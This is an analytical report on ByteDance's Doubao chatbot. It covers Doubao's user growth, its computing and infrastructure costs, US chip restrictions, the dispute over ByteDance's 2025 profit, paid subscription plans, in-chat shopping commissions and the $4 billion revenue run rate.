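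Reuters' *ByteDance's Doubao Won China's Holiday AI Chatbot Battle with 100 Million DAU* (2026) declared Doubao the winner because it had more than 100 million daily users over the holiday, according to a private survey. Qwen gained more users, though. Shi and Guo give QuestMobile's figures for the change from January to February:

| App | Increase in daily users | Daily users in February |
|---|---|---|
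| Doubao | 21.3 million | 95.8 million |
| Qwen | 32.7 million | 38 million |
| Yuanbao | 10.2 million | 17.2 million |
| Ernie Bot | 0.1 million | 0.69 million |

Divided by these gains, the spending comes to roughly 47 yuan per additional daily user for ByteDance and 105 yuan for the other three companies combined. ByteDance's figure is somewhat low, because the 1 billion yuan covers only the Gala partnership and Doubao would probably have gained some users over the holiday anyway. The new generation of models that ByteDance released two days before the Gala may also have attracted users. On the other hand, the partnership also advertised ByteDance's cloud business, so not all of the money went toward finding users for the app.

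Buying a place in the Gala could make Doubao seem familiar and respectable to the many people in its large television audience who had never used a chatbot. Subsidies instead give people a reason to try an app immediately, but some will leave once they have spent the money. Shi and Guo planned to watch to see whether the new users stayed.

Qwen kept second place, with 167.2 million monthly users in June. The growth rate in Caixin's chart implies that it had fewer than 3 million a year earlier. But the large audience Alibaba had bought did not yet use the app very often. According to 金融界's *豆包、DeepSeek分居月人均使用频次和时长首位，QuestMobile报告称AI入口大战接近尾声* (2026), the average Qwen user opened it fewer than 20 times in September 2026, compared with 72 times for the average Doubao user. Infrequent use may matter less for Qwen than for Doubao, since a person who orders dinner through Qwen once a week could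 still be a valuable customer.

### More users, but less use per person

By autumn 2026 Doubao's audience was growing more slowly. In September the average user opened the app 6.1% less often than in June and spent 7.8% less time in it, a total of 132.5 minutes for the month. DeepSeek's average user spent 136.7 minutes, up 9.5%.

If QuestMobile's June and September totals are comparable, the number of Doubao users rose by 9.6% over the same period. Combined with the fall in average time per user, that would mean the total time people spent in the app rose by only about 1%. Newcomers who use Doubao only occasionally would lower the average even if nobody else changed their habits, and 中财网 reports that most new users of AI tools were light ones. ByteDance's paid plans may also have put some people off, and students may have used the app less during the summer holidays because they had less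 homework to ask about.

People spend little time on Doubao compared with ByteDance's video apps. Its users average 132.5 minutes a month, or less than four and a half minutes a day, while Chinese people spent an average of 189.8 hours on the mobile internet in September. ByteDance's Chinese short-drama app, Hongguo, had also overtaken Doubao, with 430 million monthly users.

QuestMobile concluded that the contest to become people's main way into AI was nearly over, and that companies now had to get existing users to do more. ByteDance seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. After Doubao passed 200 million daily users, the company roughly halved the team of about 50 people who planned and evaluated general chat, TechNode reported. Some of them were to move to the teams working on Feishu and on making money from Doubao.

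### Distribution or product?

The success of ByteDance's other apps is the strongest evidence that Douyin helped Doubao reach its users. Hongguo, a short-drama app, gained an even larger audience than Doubao. Soda Music, a streaming app, had 50 million daily users in February 2026, 90% more than a year earlier, and Shi and Guo credit part of that growth to traffic from Douyin. These apps have little in common with a chatbot, but ByteDance can put a new product in front of nearly everyone in China. It would probably have found a large audience for any reasonably good chatbot.

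Tencent's Yuanbao is the best evidence that distribution alone doesn't explain Doubao's growth. WeChat had 1.154 billion monthly users in the first half of 2026, more than Douyin. Tencent also advertised Yuanbao heavily and used a model that millions of people had just heard of. Yet by June 2026 Yuanbao had about an eighth of Doubao's audience. The comparison isn't perfect, because Tencent released Yuanbao in May 2024, nine months after Doubao, and WeChat users could get AI answers without installing it. But if reach were enough, Yuanbao should have come much closer.

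People who tried Doubao kept coming back, perhaps because it was a better product. Its users open it almost twice as often as Yuanbao's users open Yuanbao, and it kept a larger share of its users than its rivals did. Reminders inside Douyin may explain part of this, but DeepSeek's users spent about as much time in their app without such reminders.

Free use helped the whole market but did little to distinguish Doubao. In May 2024 Ernie Bot was the only one of the five leading Chinese chatbots with a paid tier, which had earned less than $500,000 in over a year, while Kimi and the others were free. Doubao probably benefited more from ByteDance's large budget, which let the company serve a growing audience for free for longer than a start-up could afford.

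Rivals' mistakes and late starts helped Doubao. KrASIA stresses that it came out before Kimi and Yuanbao, though Baidu and Alibaba had both presented chatbots earlier. Baidu lost its lead, DeepSeek lost most of the attention it had won, and Alibaba's Qwen app had hardly any users until late 2025. For more than two years, ByteDance faced no sustained, effective competition from the largest companies.

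Douyin's reach and a product good enough for regular use together best explain Doubao's growth. JPMorgan made a similar argument in a January 2026 research note cited by Caixin. It took Doubao's 100 million daily users as a sign that chatbots had passed a "good-enough" threshold for ordinary people, after which companies with very large audiences could make AI a habit. This also fits what happened with DeepSeek. A much better model could outweigh Douyin's reach for a few months, but reach mattered more again once several models could do what most people wanted.

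The public figures can't show how much each part contributed. ByteDance could find out by hiding every link to Doubao from a random group of Douyin users, then comparing them with other users on how many installed the app and were still using it months later. It has very likely run a similar test but hasn't published the results.

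## What Doubao and its models cost

ByteDance publishes no accounts for Doubao, so outsiders can only put rough limits on its cost. ByteDance spends money on chips and data centres, inference (the computing for each answer), staff and marketing. Adding up these four would count some spending twice, because much of the cost of inference is a share of what ByteDance has already paid for chips.

### The budget for chips and data centres

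ByteDance spent about 150 billion yuan on AI infrastructure in 2025 and drew up a preliminary plan to spend 160 billion ($23 billion) in 2026. Both figures are for capital expenditure, which is money spent on equipment that lasts several years. They come from two people who spoke to the Financial Times, according to *ByteDance Targets RMB 160bn Capital Expenditure for AI in 2026* (Zhang and Xing, 2025). About 85 billion yuan of the 2026 plan was for AI processors.

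Caixin's breakdown adds 20 billion yuan for models and applications and 5 billion for talent and research. Companies normally treat salaries and most research as running costs. If the 160 billion includes these two sums, the plan was a broad AI budget, and the amount for equipment was somewhat less than that.

By May 2026 ByteDance had raised its 2026 capital spending plan to more than 200 billion yuan, according to *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026). One of Feng's two sources gave rising memory prices and the company's growing commitment to AI as reasons. Part of the increase therefore covers higher memory prices, so the budget has grown faster than the computing power it buys.

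Less than three weeks later, Bloomberg Law's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026) reported that ByteDance was discussing spending as much as $70 billion that year, or roughly 480 billion yuan, more than double the previous year's spending. That would be more than triple the 150 billion yuan in the Financial Times report, so the figure probably covers equipment for the whole company and not only for AI. According to 鞭牛士Bianews' *字节跳动获超过300亿美元巨额银行贷款* (2026), ByteDance was still considering the $70 billion in August and had also discussed spending $100 billion in 2027 if business stayed good.

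The 160 billion yuan figure is therefore out of date. The best-supported figure for 2026 is more than 200 billion yuan, and the highest reported is $70 billion. Even that is less than a tenth of the $725 billion that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together planned to spend this year.

### What the money can buy

ByteDance can't simply spend its processor budget on the best chips, because the US restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, most importantly those of Nvidia, the leading supplier. Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip from its previous generation. But Beijing controls imports, and it had not yet allowed Chinese companies to buy the H200 when Feng's article appeared in May 2026. SiliconANGLE's *TiKTok parent ByteDance to beef up AI infrastructure spending to $23B* (2025) explains that the Chinese government wanted to protect the country's young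 chip industry.

ByteDance had planned a test order of 20,000 H200s at about $20,000 each, or about $400 million in total. That is about 3% of the 85 billion yuan for processors. The sources said the company might spend much more if it could buy the chip freely.

ByteDance got around the restrictions partly by leasing data centres abroad, where it could legally use Nvidia's most advanced chips to train models and serve customers outside China. It was spending billions of dollars a year on these leases. Rent usually counts as an operating expense, so the capital expenditure figures leave it out. ByteDance is also expanding its infrastructure abroad, with a $25 billion project in Thailand and a $1.2 billion data centre in Finland, according to The Decoder's *ByteDance plans over $30 billion for AI expansion*.

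In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened the rules on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, most of them in Southeast Asia. Reuters then reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent were moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese suppliers. According to Faisal (2026), in *Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance Shift 2027 Nvidia Budgets to Homegrown Chips*, they had not decided how much to move because they were waiting to see how strictly Washington would enforce the rules.

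ByteDance plans to spend more on processors it designs itself and to buy others from Huawei and Cambricon, according to TechNode's *Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly shift AI chip budgets to domestic suppliers* (2026). Some smaller Chinese chipmakers may benefit too. Analysts thought Iluvatar CoreX had the best chance among them, Liu reported in June in *Which Chinese chipmakers will win a share of ByteDance’s AI billions?* (2026). But Chinese factories can make only a limited number of advanced chips, and US restrictions limit Chinese designers' access to the best factories abroad. Both limits also apply to the chips ByteDance designs.

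Chinese chips are easier to use for some jobs than for others. 高 and 陈 (2026) write in the LatePost article *字节豆包日收入不足百万，Seedance毛利率达70%* that training a leading model still takes Nvidia's or Google's chips, while running a finished video model is less demanding. A video model can process a large batch of data at once, while a language model works token by token and needs more memory and faster links between chips. Most of Doubao's work is with language, so Chinese chips are harder to use for it.

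Since then ByteDance has pre-trained its Seed-OSS models on Chinese chips, according to Yicai's *ByteDance Trains AI Models on Chinese Chips, Shuns Shortcuts* (2026). The company sees this as preparation for larger training runs on the next generation of Chinese processors, which suggests it doesn't yet rely on Chinese chips for its biggest models.

Buildings and electricity add to the cost. ServerNews' *ByteDance заняла пятую часть мощностей дата-центров в КНР* (2026) reports an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that ByteDance uses about a fifth of China's data-centre capacity, which totals more than 24 gigawatts, and leases most of its share from other operators. 高 and 陈, however, write that ByteDance's main computing costs come from its own data centres and chips. Both accounts could be partly right if ByteDance rents many of the buildings and owns the machines inside them, which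 is a common arrangement.

### From billions of tokens to trillions

The Doubao models processed 120 billion tokens a day in May 2024, according to Yicai (2024). TechNode reported daily totals of more than 30 trillion in October 2025 and more than 50 trillion that December. The figure passed 120 trillion in early April 2026 and 180 trillion in June, according to *火山引擎发布豆包大模型2.1 Pro* (李, 2026). Between May 2024 and April 2026, the daily total grew a thousandfold, doubling about every ten weeks.

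Tan Dai, the president of Volcano Engine, said in June that there was no sign at all of a slowdown. Whether growth slowed depends on the measure. ByteDance's daily token total rose by a little over 20 trillion each month, both from December to April and from April to June. But it grew 2.4-fold in the first period and only 1.5-fold in the second, which was a few weeks shorter.

The token count covers every use of the Doubao models, and the app can account for only part of it. If the app's 200 million daily users had used all 180 trillion tokens, each would have used 900,000 a day, enough to fill three or four long books. QuestMobile's figures for September imply that a daily user spends only about nine minutes in the app. The model processes the earlier conversation again before each reply, which raises the count, but this is very unlikely to explain so high a figure.

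Companies that buy access through Volcano Engine use some of the rest. More than 200 of them use over a trillion tokens a year each, according to 证券时报's *两年增长1500倍，豆包大模型，最新发布* (2026). Two hundred trillion tokens a year is only about 0.5 trillion a day.

The same article gives a better measure of this business. Customers of China's public clouds used 1,944 trillion tokens in 2025, and Volcano Engine supplied 49.5% of them, an average of about 2.6 trillion a day. In October 2025 the Doubao models were processing more than ten times that. So unless outside customers' use grew extremely fast late in the year, ByteDance's own products were using most of the tokens. Those products include the Doubao app, Douyin and Feishu, but ByteDance doesn't publish the split.

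People have little reason to limit their use of the app when it is free. A user who isn't satisfied with a picture can ask for another at ByteDance's expense. Reasoning also adds tokens that the user may never read.

Voice and video add to the cost because the model has to process a continuous stream. If the app sent the model one picture a second during a video call, and each picture took up 250 tokens, a five-minute call would use 75,000 tokens for the pictures alone, compared with perhaps 1,000 for a short written question and its answer. These numbers are only an illustration, and ByteDance's system may compress the pictures much further. In a full-duplex call, the model also has to process audio while nobody is speaking.

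黄 (2026) argues in *字节开始跟你算账了*, an article for the business site Huxiu, that AI lacks the economies of scale of WeChat or Douyin because each answer needs its own computing. This is mostly right, though a busy service leaves its chips idle less often. ByteDance's models have also become more efficient. Without those gains, a thousandfold rise in tokens would have needed about a thousand times as much computing power, more than ByteDance could have bought.

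### What the app costs to run

高 and 陈 estimate that by May 2026 the Doubao app was using tens of millions of yuan of computing a day, which is the closest available figure to a unit cost. They started from the prices Volcano Engine charges its customers, estimated the cost from the models' gross margin (the share of the price left after direct costs), and then allowed for how people use the app. An error at any of these steps would change the result, so only the order of magnitude is useful.

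At an assumed 15 to 20 minutes of use a day, text chat costs only a few fen (hundredths of a yuan) per person. At three fen each, 200 million people would cost 6 million yuan a day. The rest of the tens of millions of yuan in daily costs must come from functions such as reasoning, image recognition, and voice and video calls, which cost several times to dozens of times as much as text chat.

A small group of users could therefore account for most of the cost. If nine-tenths of the 200 million users cost three fen each a day, they would cost 5.4 million yuan a day. If the other tenth cost 30 times as much per person, they would cost 18 million yuan a day, more than three-quarters of the combined total.

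LatePost's article also reports that Seedance, ByteDance's video model, took in over 1 billion yuan in a single month, roughly offsetting the app's computing cost. That allows a more exact guess for the app of about 33 million yuan a day, or 12 billion a year. But DoNews' *2亿人用不活一个豆包* (2026) reports that Tan Dai said all the published figures for Seedance's income were wrong and too high. He gave no correct figure, and as the seller he may have had reasons to understate the income. His objection doesn't affect the estimate of "tens of millions", which doesn't depend on Seedance.

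ByteDance hasn't reported a loss for the app. LatePost put the app's income at less than 1 million yuan a day before paid plans began, so on these figures its loss was nearly as large as its running cost. Marketing cost much less than running the app. The 1 billion yuan that ByteDance paid for the Spring Festival Gala would have covered about a month of the running cost.

Huxiu's estimate is much higher, at 130 to 240 million yuan a day, but it covers all 180 trillion tokens. Huxiu presents it as Doubao's cost, which is misleading if "Doubao" means the app. That is between 0.7 and 1.3 yuan per million tokens. For Doubao 2.1 Pro, Volcano Engine charges 6 yuan per million input tokens, 30 yuan per million output tokens, and 1.2 yuan per million input tokens that it has recently processed and stored. Huxiu's figure can be right only if most tokens go through cheaper models or are repeated input,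 or if ByteDance's costs are far below its prices, all of which is plausible.

If both estimates are roughly correct, the app accounts for between a seventh and a quarter of the cost of running ByteDance's models.

### Why 420 yuan per user is too much

Dividing the equipment budget by the number of users gives a simple measure of Doubao's cost. The original 2026 budget of 160 billion yuan comes to about 420 yuan ($60) for each of the 382 million monthly users Doubao had in June. The raised budget of 200 billion yuan comes to more than 520 yuan per user.

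This makes Doubao look far more expensive than it is. The equipment also serves Douyin, TikTok and Volcano Engine's customers, and it lasts for years. Accountants spread its price over its expected life as depreciation. If the equipment lasts five years, a fifth of the 160 billion yuan, or 32 billion, is charged to 2026. The machines that ByteDance bought in 2025 are still in use and add 30 billion. The total is 62 billion yuan, or about 160 yuan per user.

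If a quarter of the equipment's work is for Doubao, Doubao's share of the cost is about 40 yuan per user. LatePost's estimate of the running cost is a little over 30 yuan per user a year. The similarity between the two results proves little because the quarter is a guess. The equipment calculation also leaves out electricity, rent, wages and anything ByteDance bought before 2025.

Spreading the cost of equipment over several years lowers the annual charge less as spending continues. If ByteDance spent 160 billion yuan every year and spread each year's cost equally over five years, the charge in the fifth year would include a fifth of the cost of each of five sets of equipment, or the full 160 billion.

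The annual cost of AI chips depends on how long they stay useful, which nobody knows. 85 billion yuan of processors costs about 14 billion yuan a year if spread over six years, or about 28 billion if spread over three. 高 and 陈 point out that American companies face the same question, because new chips arrive so quickly that old ones may not be worth running for as long as ordinary servers.

### Shares for the staff

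ByteDance also has to pay the people who build the models, and rivals are keen to hire them. In the last quarter of 2025, it began giving staff in its model business virtual shares in Doubao, initially valued at $10 each. It later offered to buy shares back at $13.08 each, according to CnTechPost's *ByteDance 2025 profit plunges over 70% as AI spending surges* (2026).

Virtual shares usually entitle an employee to a payment linked to the value of the business, without ownership or a vote. The value of 10,000 Doubao virtual shares would have risen from $100,000 to $130,800. The value of ByteDance's ordinary shares depends mostly on Douyin and TikTok, so they also reward AI researchers for other people's work. The Doubao shares follow the AI business more closely and give researchers a reason to stay until the next buyback.

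No stock market sets the price, though. ByteDance announced the 30.8% rise itself while it was trying to keep its staff, so the rise is weak evidence of what an outside investor would pay for Doubao. The plan's total cost also depends on how many shares ByteDance has granted, a number it hasn't published.

Some of the work behind the models needs many people. According to 高 and 陈, the team that checks training data grew from about 1,500 to more than 3,000 people in the first half of 2026, mainly to clean data for programming models. ByteDance also set out to recruit more than 7,000 interns worldwide, many for AI and research.

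### The dispute over the 2025 profit

In April 2026 the Chinese newspaper Securities Times reported that ByteDance's net profit had fallen by more than 70% in 2025, and blamed AI spending in the second half of the year. In *ByteDance’s Annual Profit Tumbles Over 70% on TikTok Owner's AI Investment*, Lv (2026) cited a similar account from a source familiar with the matter. Lv calculated that profit had dropped from $33 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

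In a public post, Li Liang, a vice-president of Douyin Group, didn't deny the figure but said it followed International Financial Reporting Standards and included changes in the cost of preferred shares and options. Without those changes, revenue and profit had both grown, according to The Standard (2026). The operating margin, the share of revenue left after the costs of running the business, had fallen only slightly in the second half of the year. Caixin's *Tech Brief (April 21)* (2026) reports that Li attributed this to slower growth in Douyin's online shopping as well as to investment in new businesses.

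Preferred shares can lower a private company's reported profit when investors think the company is worth more. Investors in private companies often hold these shares, which they can convert into ordinary ones or, in some cases, hand back for money. Under international accounting standards, the company may have to record them as a debt at their current value. If they are worth $20 billion in January and $30 billion in December, the debt has grown by $10 billion, and the company reports a loss of that size although no money has left its account. Employee stock options can have a similar effect if the company has promised to settle them in cash.

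ByteDance hasn't published the calculation, so it isn't certain that its shares work exactly like this. But the other explanation, AI spending, is hard to believe given the size of the depreciation. ByteDance spent about 150 billion yuan on AI infrastructure in 2025. Even if it had bought everything on 1 January, a year's depreciation at one fifth would be 30 billion yuan, or roughly $4 billion, about a sixth of the reported fall. AI could explain the rest only if ByteDance had some $20 billion of extra running costs in one year, for things such as rent, research and salaries.

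Other reports also support Li. Bloomberg's sources put the 2025 profit at roughly $50 billion. 高 and 陈 write that 200 billion yuan was about 60% of that year's profit, which gives a similar total. Both figures very probably exclude the share and option costs. The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending* reports that net profit in the first half of 2026 fell by a single-digit percentage, so it must have been between $20 billion and about $22 billion in the first half of 2025. If net profit for all of 2025 was only $9 billion on the same measure, ByteDance would have lost more than $11 billion in the second half. The operating margin fell only slightly, which rules out such a loss.

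Li works for the company and had an obvious interest in reassuring people, but his explanation fits the other figures much better than the original report does. The 70% fall shouldn't serve as a measure of what AI cost ByteDance.

The results for the first half of 2026 are better evidence. Revenue rose by about 30% while profit fell, and the net profit margin was about 16.7%, according to 凤凰网's *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (2026). These figures imply revenue of about $120 billion and a margin of 22% to 24% a year earlier. At that earlier margin, ByteDance would have earned $6 billion to $9 billion more in those six months.

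AI was reportedly the main reason for the missing profit. By LatePost's estimate, the Doubao app would have used about 6 billion yuan (less than $1 billion) of computing in six months. So most of that money was spent elsewhere, probably on training, equipment for other products and the enterprise business.

### Paying the bill

ByteDance can pay for much of this spending itself. A budget of 200 billion yuan (about $30 billion) is well below Bloomberg's figure for its 2025 profit, but one of $70 billion would be well above it. The company has also agreed to sell its games studio Moonton for more than $6 billion and has borrowed heavily.

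In September 2026 ByteDance secured a $29.6 billion bank loan, nearly three times the size of its previous one in 2024. It had asked for $20 billion and received offers of more than $30 billion, according to *ByteDance raises $29.6bn, Asia’s second-biggest loan this year* (Dina, 2026). The loan is officially for general purposes, so it isn't all for AI.

Many Chinese companies have tighter finances, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent already have negative cash flows. The research firm Rhodium Group studied 13 listed companies and expects their spending on AI infrastructure to double this year to 932 billion yuan. Logan Wright, who co-wrote the study, thinks a lack of money will probably limit Chinese AI more than a lack of chips in the long run, according to ChinaTechNews's *China’s tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026).

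The study doesn't cover ByteDance because it isn't publicly listed. For now, ByteDance's position looks like the reverse. Banks offered it more money than it had asked for, while two governments were limiting which chips it could buy. 高 and 陈 expect Doubao would use more computing if ByteDance could get more chips, so the shortage may be keeping Doubao's costs down.

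## How ByteDance earns money from Doubao

The Doubao app had no paid version from its launch in August 2023 until June 2026. For most of that time, ByteDance earned money from its language technology mainly by selling it to other businesses, initially at very low prices.

### The price war of 2024

Volcano Engine charges its business customers by the token. On 15 May 2024, it set the price of its main model at 0.0008 yuan per 1,000 tokens of input, which is the text a customer sends to the model. One yuan therefore paid for 1.25 million input tokens, the length of four or five long books. ByteDance said this was 99.3% below the usual industry price.

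DeepSeek had started the price cuts nine days earlier by charging 1 yuan per million input tokens. ByteDance's price was 0.8 yuan, and its larger rivals responded within a week. On 21 May Alibaba cut the price of one Qwen model from 20 yuan to 0.5 yuan per million, and Baidu made two of its smaller models free. Tencent and iFlytek each offered a free model the next day.

ByteDance had good reasons to sell so cheaply. Volcano Engine had entered the cloud business late and needed customers. Developers who have built a product on one model have to test everything again before switching, so early customers tend to stay, and they may also buy storage and other services. More traffic also lowers the cost of each token, because mixture-of-experts models use chips efficiently only when many requests arrive together. Unlike a start-up, ByteDance could cover any losses from its advertising income.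 It doesn't publish its costs, so outsiders can't tell whether it was selling at a loss.

The famous price covered only input, and output costs more. Doubao 1.6, the 2025 model, still cost 0.8 yuan per million input tokens for short requests, but 8 yuan per million output tokens, according to Beijing Daily's *豆包拟推付费订阅服务 大模型将告别免费时代？* (2026). A shop whose chatbot answered a million questions a day, with 500 tokens in each question and 200 in each answer, would pay 2,000 yuan a day, of which 1,600 would be for output. With Doubao 2.1 Pro, which costs 6 yuan for input and 30 for output, the same work would cost 9,000 yuan. ByteDance no longer sells its best model at price-war rates, though the newer model is more capable and the shop could choose a cheaper one.

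Huxiu reports that several companies in China have cut the price of general models, while the most capable models, which handle long and difficult jobs, have become more expensive. By mid-May 2026, Zhipu, a Beijing model developer, had raised its prices three times that year, by more than 60% in total. A business will pay more for a model that saves a programmer several hours than for one that answers simple questions.

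### The paid plans

On 4 May 2026, news spread on the social network Weibo that ByteDance had added subscription prices to Doubao's page in Apple's App Store. The company began testing the plans on 1 June and began selling them as Doubao Professional on 24 June.

| Plan | Price per month, renewing automatically | Price per year |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 68 yuan (about $10) | 688 yuan |
| Enhanced | 200 yuan | 2,048 yuan |
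| Advanced | 500 yuan | 5,088 yuan |

Yicai's *豆包将推付费版，第三方称上月月活首次下滑* (2026) reported that searching, writing, making images, and voice and video calls stayed free. The paid plans are for heavier work, such as software development, data analysis and design, which is also free up to a limit. A small group of heavy users probably accounts for most of the app's cost, so it makes sense to charge only them.

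Doubao's prices are high for China. Kimi's cheapest plan costs 49 yuan a month, and Zhipu's and MiniMax's cost between 30 and 60. According to Huxiu, Chinese users are willing to pay an average of 48.3 yuan a month for AI. Huxiu also argues that Doubao's paid plans don't suit its audience, because students and older people have little use for the paid tools and many professionals think the tools aren't good enough. Baidu started charging 49.9 yuan a month for Ernie Bot in November 2023 but gave up in April 2025.

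Many people reacted angrily. In a Weibo poll in May, 88,000 of 91,000 voters said they would not pay (闫, 2026, *豆包收费，哪来的底气？*). Such a poll mostly attracts annoyed people, and few would vote to pay for something they get for free. The complaints from people who paid during the test are more useful. They saw little difference between the paid and free versions, and at busy times waited more than two minutes for a task to start.

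For *豆包收费背后*, 路 (2026) interviewed some of the first subscribers. A blogger who reviews competitors' articles every two weeks found the paid version several times faster at collecting them, but making a few tables used up her allowance for hours. A chemistry teacher liked the virtual experiments it designed but found even 68 yuan hard to afford on his salary. An online seller was happy with the 200-yuan plan because it helped her earn at least 2,000 yuan more a month from product reviews.

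ByteDance hasn't disclosed how many people subscribe. Morgan Stanley estimated that subscriptions could bring in between $101 million and $1.5 billion a year, assuming that 0.3% to 3% of 345 to 525 million monthly users pay. Both ends of the range work out to a little under $100 a year per subscriber, close to the yearly price of the Standard plan, so the range is wide almost entirely because the number of subscribers is uncertain.

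If the app uses about 12 billion yuan of computing a year, a guess based on LatePost's figures, about 17 million subscribers paying 688 yuan a year would cover that cost. This is about 4% of Doubao's monthly users in September, more than Morgan Stanley's highest assumption. Doubao could reach that share, since 6.1% of ChatGPT's users reportedly pay after three years of subscriptions. But subscribers use more computing than other users, so Doubao would need more than 17 million of them.

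### Did the plans drive users away?

Doubao lost about 6.1 million monthly users in May 2026, a fall of 1.81% to 330 million, according to AICPB, a site that ranks AI products. AICPB's founder, Li Bangzhu, called this a worrying sign and said ByteDance may have started charging too early. 中财网's *第三方数据显示豆包推出付费计划后月活减少610万* (2026) relays these comments from the South China Morning Post and notes that Alibaba owns both the newspaper and Qwen.

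The plans were not yet on sale in May, so only the news about them could have driven people away. Some may have deleted the app in protest, or because they thought the whole app would soon cost money. ByteDance's clearest statement of what would stay free did not come until 3 June.

QuestMobile's figures make a large loss unlikely. They show 345 million users in March, about 368.5 million in May and 382.3 million in June. To lose 6 million users in May on this count, Doubao would have had to gain almost 30 million in April. The simpler explanation is that the two firms' estimates differ, though such a gain is possible. AICPB's total for May was 38 million lower than QuestMobile's, and a 1.81% fall is small for an estimate of this kind.

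Doubao also gained nearly 14 million users in June, when ByteDance tested the plans and began selling them, and had 419 million by September. Doubao may have lost some users for a few weeks because of the announcement, but there is no sign of a lasting loss. It might still have grown faster without the plans. People also used the app less between June and September, but the plans are only one of several possible causes.

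### Shopping in the chat

Before the subscriptions, Doubao earned little, mostly from shopping commissions. In the first half of 2026, people bought about 10 million yuan of goods a day through the app, and it earned less than 1 million yuan a day. The Chinese technology publication 字母榜 cites these figures from LatePost in *为了带货，豆包先开口了* (2026).

ByteDance began connecting Doubao to Douyin's online shop in October 2025, a month after Zhao Qi took charge of the app. At first, Doubao added links to products and sent buyers to Douyin to pay. Later they could pay without leaving the chat. For the sales around 11 November 2026, China's largest shopping event, ByteDance added live shopping broadcasts to Doubao's answers and offered discounts that weren't available on Douyin. A down jacket with a list price of 999 yuan cost 919 yuan on Douyin and 894 yuan in Doubao.

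Doubao also began to suggest purchases without being asked. In one of 字母榜's tests, it mentioned the colder weather and then offered coupons, including 900 yuan off a purchase of 7,000 yuan. By 10 November, a shopping page inside the app recommended products based on information about the user. After the testers asked Doubao about laundry detergent, the page showed them detergent. It also showed them beds after they watched a broadcast selling beds on Douyin (*豆包的馅儿，是抖音商城*, 2026). This suggests that ByteDance combines data from the two apps, but the company didn't respond to the testers' questions.

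On 24 November ByteDance was testing a separate "Doubao Shopping" button with some users. A reporter for 紫牛新闻 asked Doubao for a warm, good-value down jacket for a ten-year-old boy. The app had her link a Douyin account and took her to Douyin's shop. When she returned to the chat, Doubao offered to compare popular jackets and suggested three, priced at 284, 309 and 416 yuan, with notes on fit, filling and buyers' reviews.

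Sellers can see how many people viewed and bought their products through Doubao, according to 紫牛新闻's *豆包参与电商双11上线新功能，打通用户购物与商家经营链路* (2026). They can also see which products people often ask about but few shops offer. Sellers pay no extra fee to appear, so this is not advertising in the usual sense, but a coupon shown during a conversation is very similar to an advertisement.

If ByteDance keeps a tenth of each sale, which is more than LatePost's figures imply, Doubao would need to sell about 330 million yuan of goods a day to cover its daily computing cost of about 33 million yuan. That is 33 times what it sold in early 2026, but only about 2.5% of Douyin's sales, which a broker estimated at roughly 13 billion yuan a day in the first half of the year. However, about 90% of Doubao's users also use Douyin, and ByteDance gains little if they buy through Doubao what they would have bought on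 Douyin.

Commission also gives ByteDance a reason to have Doubao recommend products that ByteDance can sell. Users have some protection, because Doubao can compare prices on different platforms if they upload a screenshot. None of the reporters who tested it found that commission had changed an answer, but a user could not easily tell if it had.

### What the $4 billion measures

In July 2026 ByteDance disclosed that its language-model business had reached an annualised revenue run rate of $4 billion. The figure is based on average consumption in July, according to Caixin Global. It is equivalent to about $11 million a day for a full year. ByteDance had not earned that much over the previous 12 months, and its revenue over a full year will differ from $4 billion if consumption grows or shrinks quickly.

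The Next Web's *ByteDance quietly makes $4bn a year from AI* (2026) is wrong to treat this daily figure as a year's income. Nearly all of the money must come from outside the Doubao app, most likely from Volcano Engine's business customers, because $11 million a day is about 75 million yuan, and the app earned less than 1 million yuan a day in the first half of the year. The figure is revenue, so ByteDance still has to pay for chips, electricity and staff out of it.

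The Doubao models processed about 180 trillion tokens a day in June. Across all those tokens, 75 million yuan a day averages about 0.4 yuan per million, half the input price that disrupted the market in 2024. The newer models are priced much higher than that, so ByteDance is probably paid for only a small share of the tokens. This fits the earlier evidence that its own products use most of the tokens.

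The run rate is about 17% of the $23 billion that ByteDance originally planned to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026. This doesn't mean that the business recovers 17% of its costs:

- The equipment also serves Douyin and TikTok. Spread over five years, the 2025 and 2026 purchases cost about $9 billion for 2026, and the run rate is about 44% of that.
- The $4 billion has to pay for electricity, rent and wages before any of it can go towards equipment.
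- ByteDance has since raised its plans. The run rate is about 13% of a $30 billion budget, and less than 6% of the $70 billion that the company has discussed.

The language-model business brings in less than 2% of ByteDance's revenue, based on the first-half pace reported by 董 in *字节跳动上半年营收直追Meta，但受AI投入拖累，利润降至200亿美元*. ByteDance therefore can't yet pay for this expansion from model sales.

American laboratories earn far more than ByteDance. EconoTimes' *ByteDance Leads Six Chinese AI Firms in $11 Billion Annual Revenue Estimate* (2026) puts OpenAI and Anthropic at a combined $105 billion a year in November, about 26 times ByteDance's figure. Yicai's June report had put their combined run rate at about $71 billion. ByteDance's lower prices explain part of the gap. In February, its best model cost about a tenth as much per output token as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

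ByteDance announced a $4 billion run rate in July and said this was higher than those of all other Chinese model developers combined, but it didn't name them. In the November estimate, the other five companies together earn $7 billion. They may have grown since July, or ByteDance may have left out one of the larger ones. The estimate still lists ByteDance at $4 billion, which is probably out of date.

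### The turn to office work

On 30 July 2026, ByteDance broke up Feishu, its workplace software business, but kept Feishu's existing products. The product team joined Doubao's product team under Zhao Qi, and Feishu's head, Xie Xin, now reports to Zhao. Sales, marketing and customer service staff moved to Volcano Engine under Tan Dai, and the engineers moved to Flow, the department that runs the Doubao app. Feishu had been one of six main business units whose leaders reported directly to the chief executive, Liang Rubo.

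Liang told staff in August that AI for work was developing faster than expected and that business customers had become more important, according to Caijing's *字节跳动发布“豆包工作”，大厂AI办公竞争加剧* (2026). Businesses are easier to charge than the public. Much of the traffic the big companies bought during the Lunar New Year holiday soon disappeared, Yicai Global's *ByteDance Launches Doubao Work as China’s Tech Giants Pivot to Office AI* (2026) reports.

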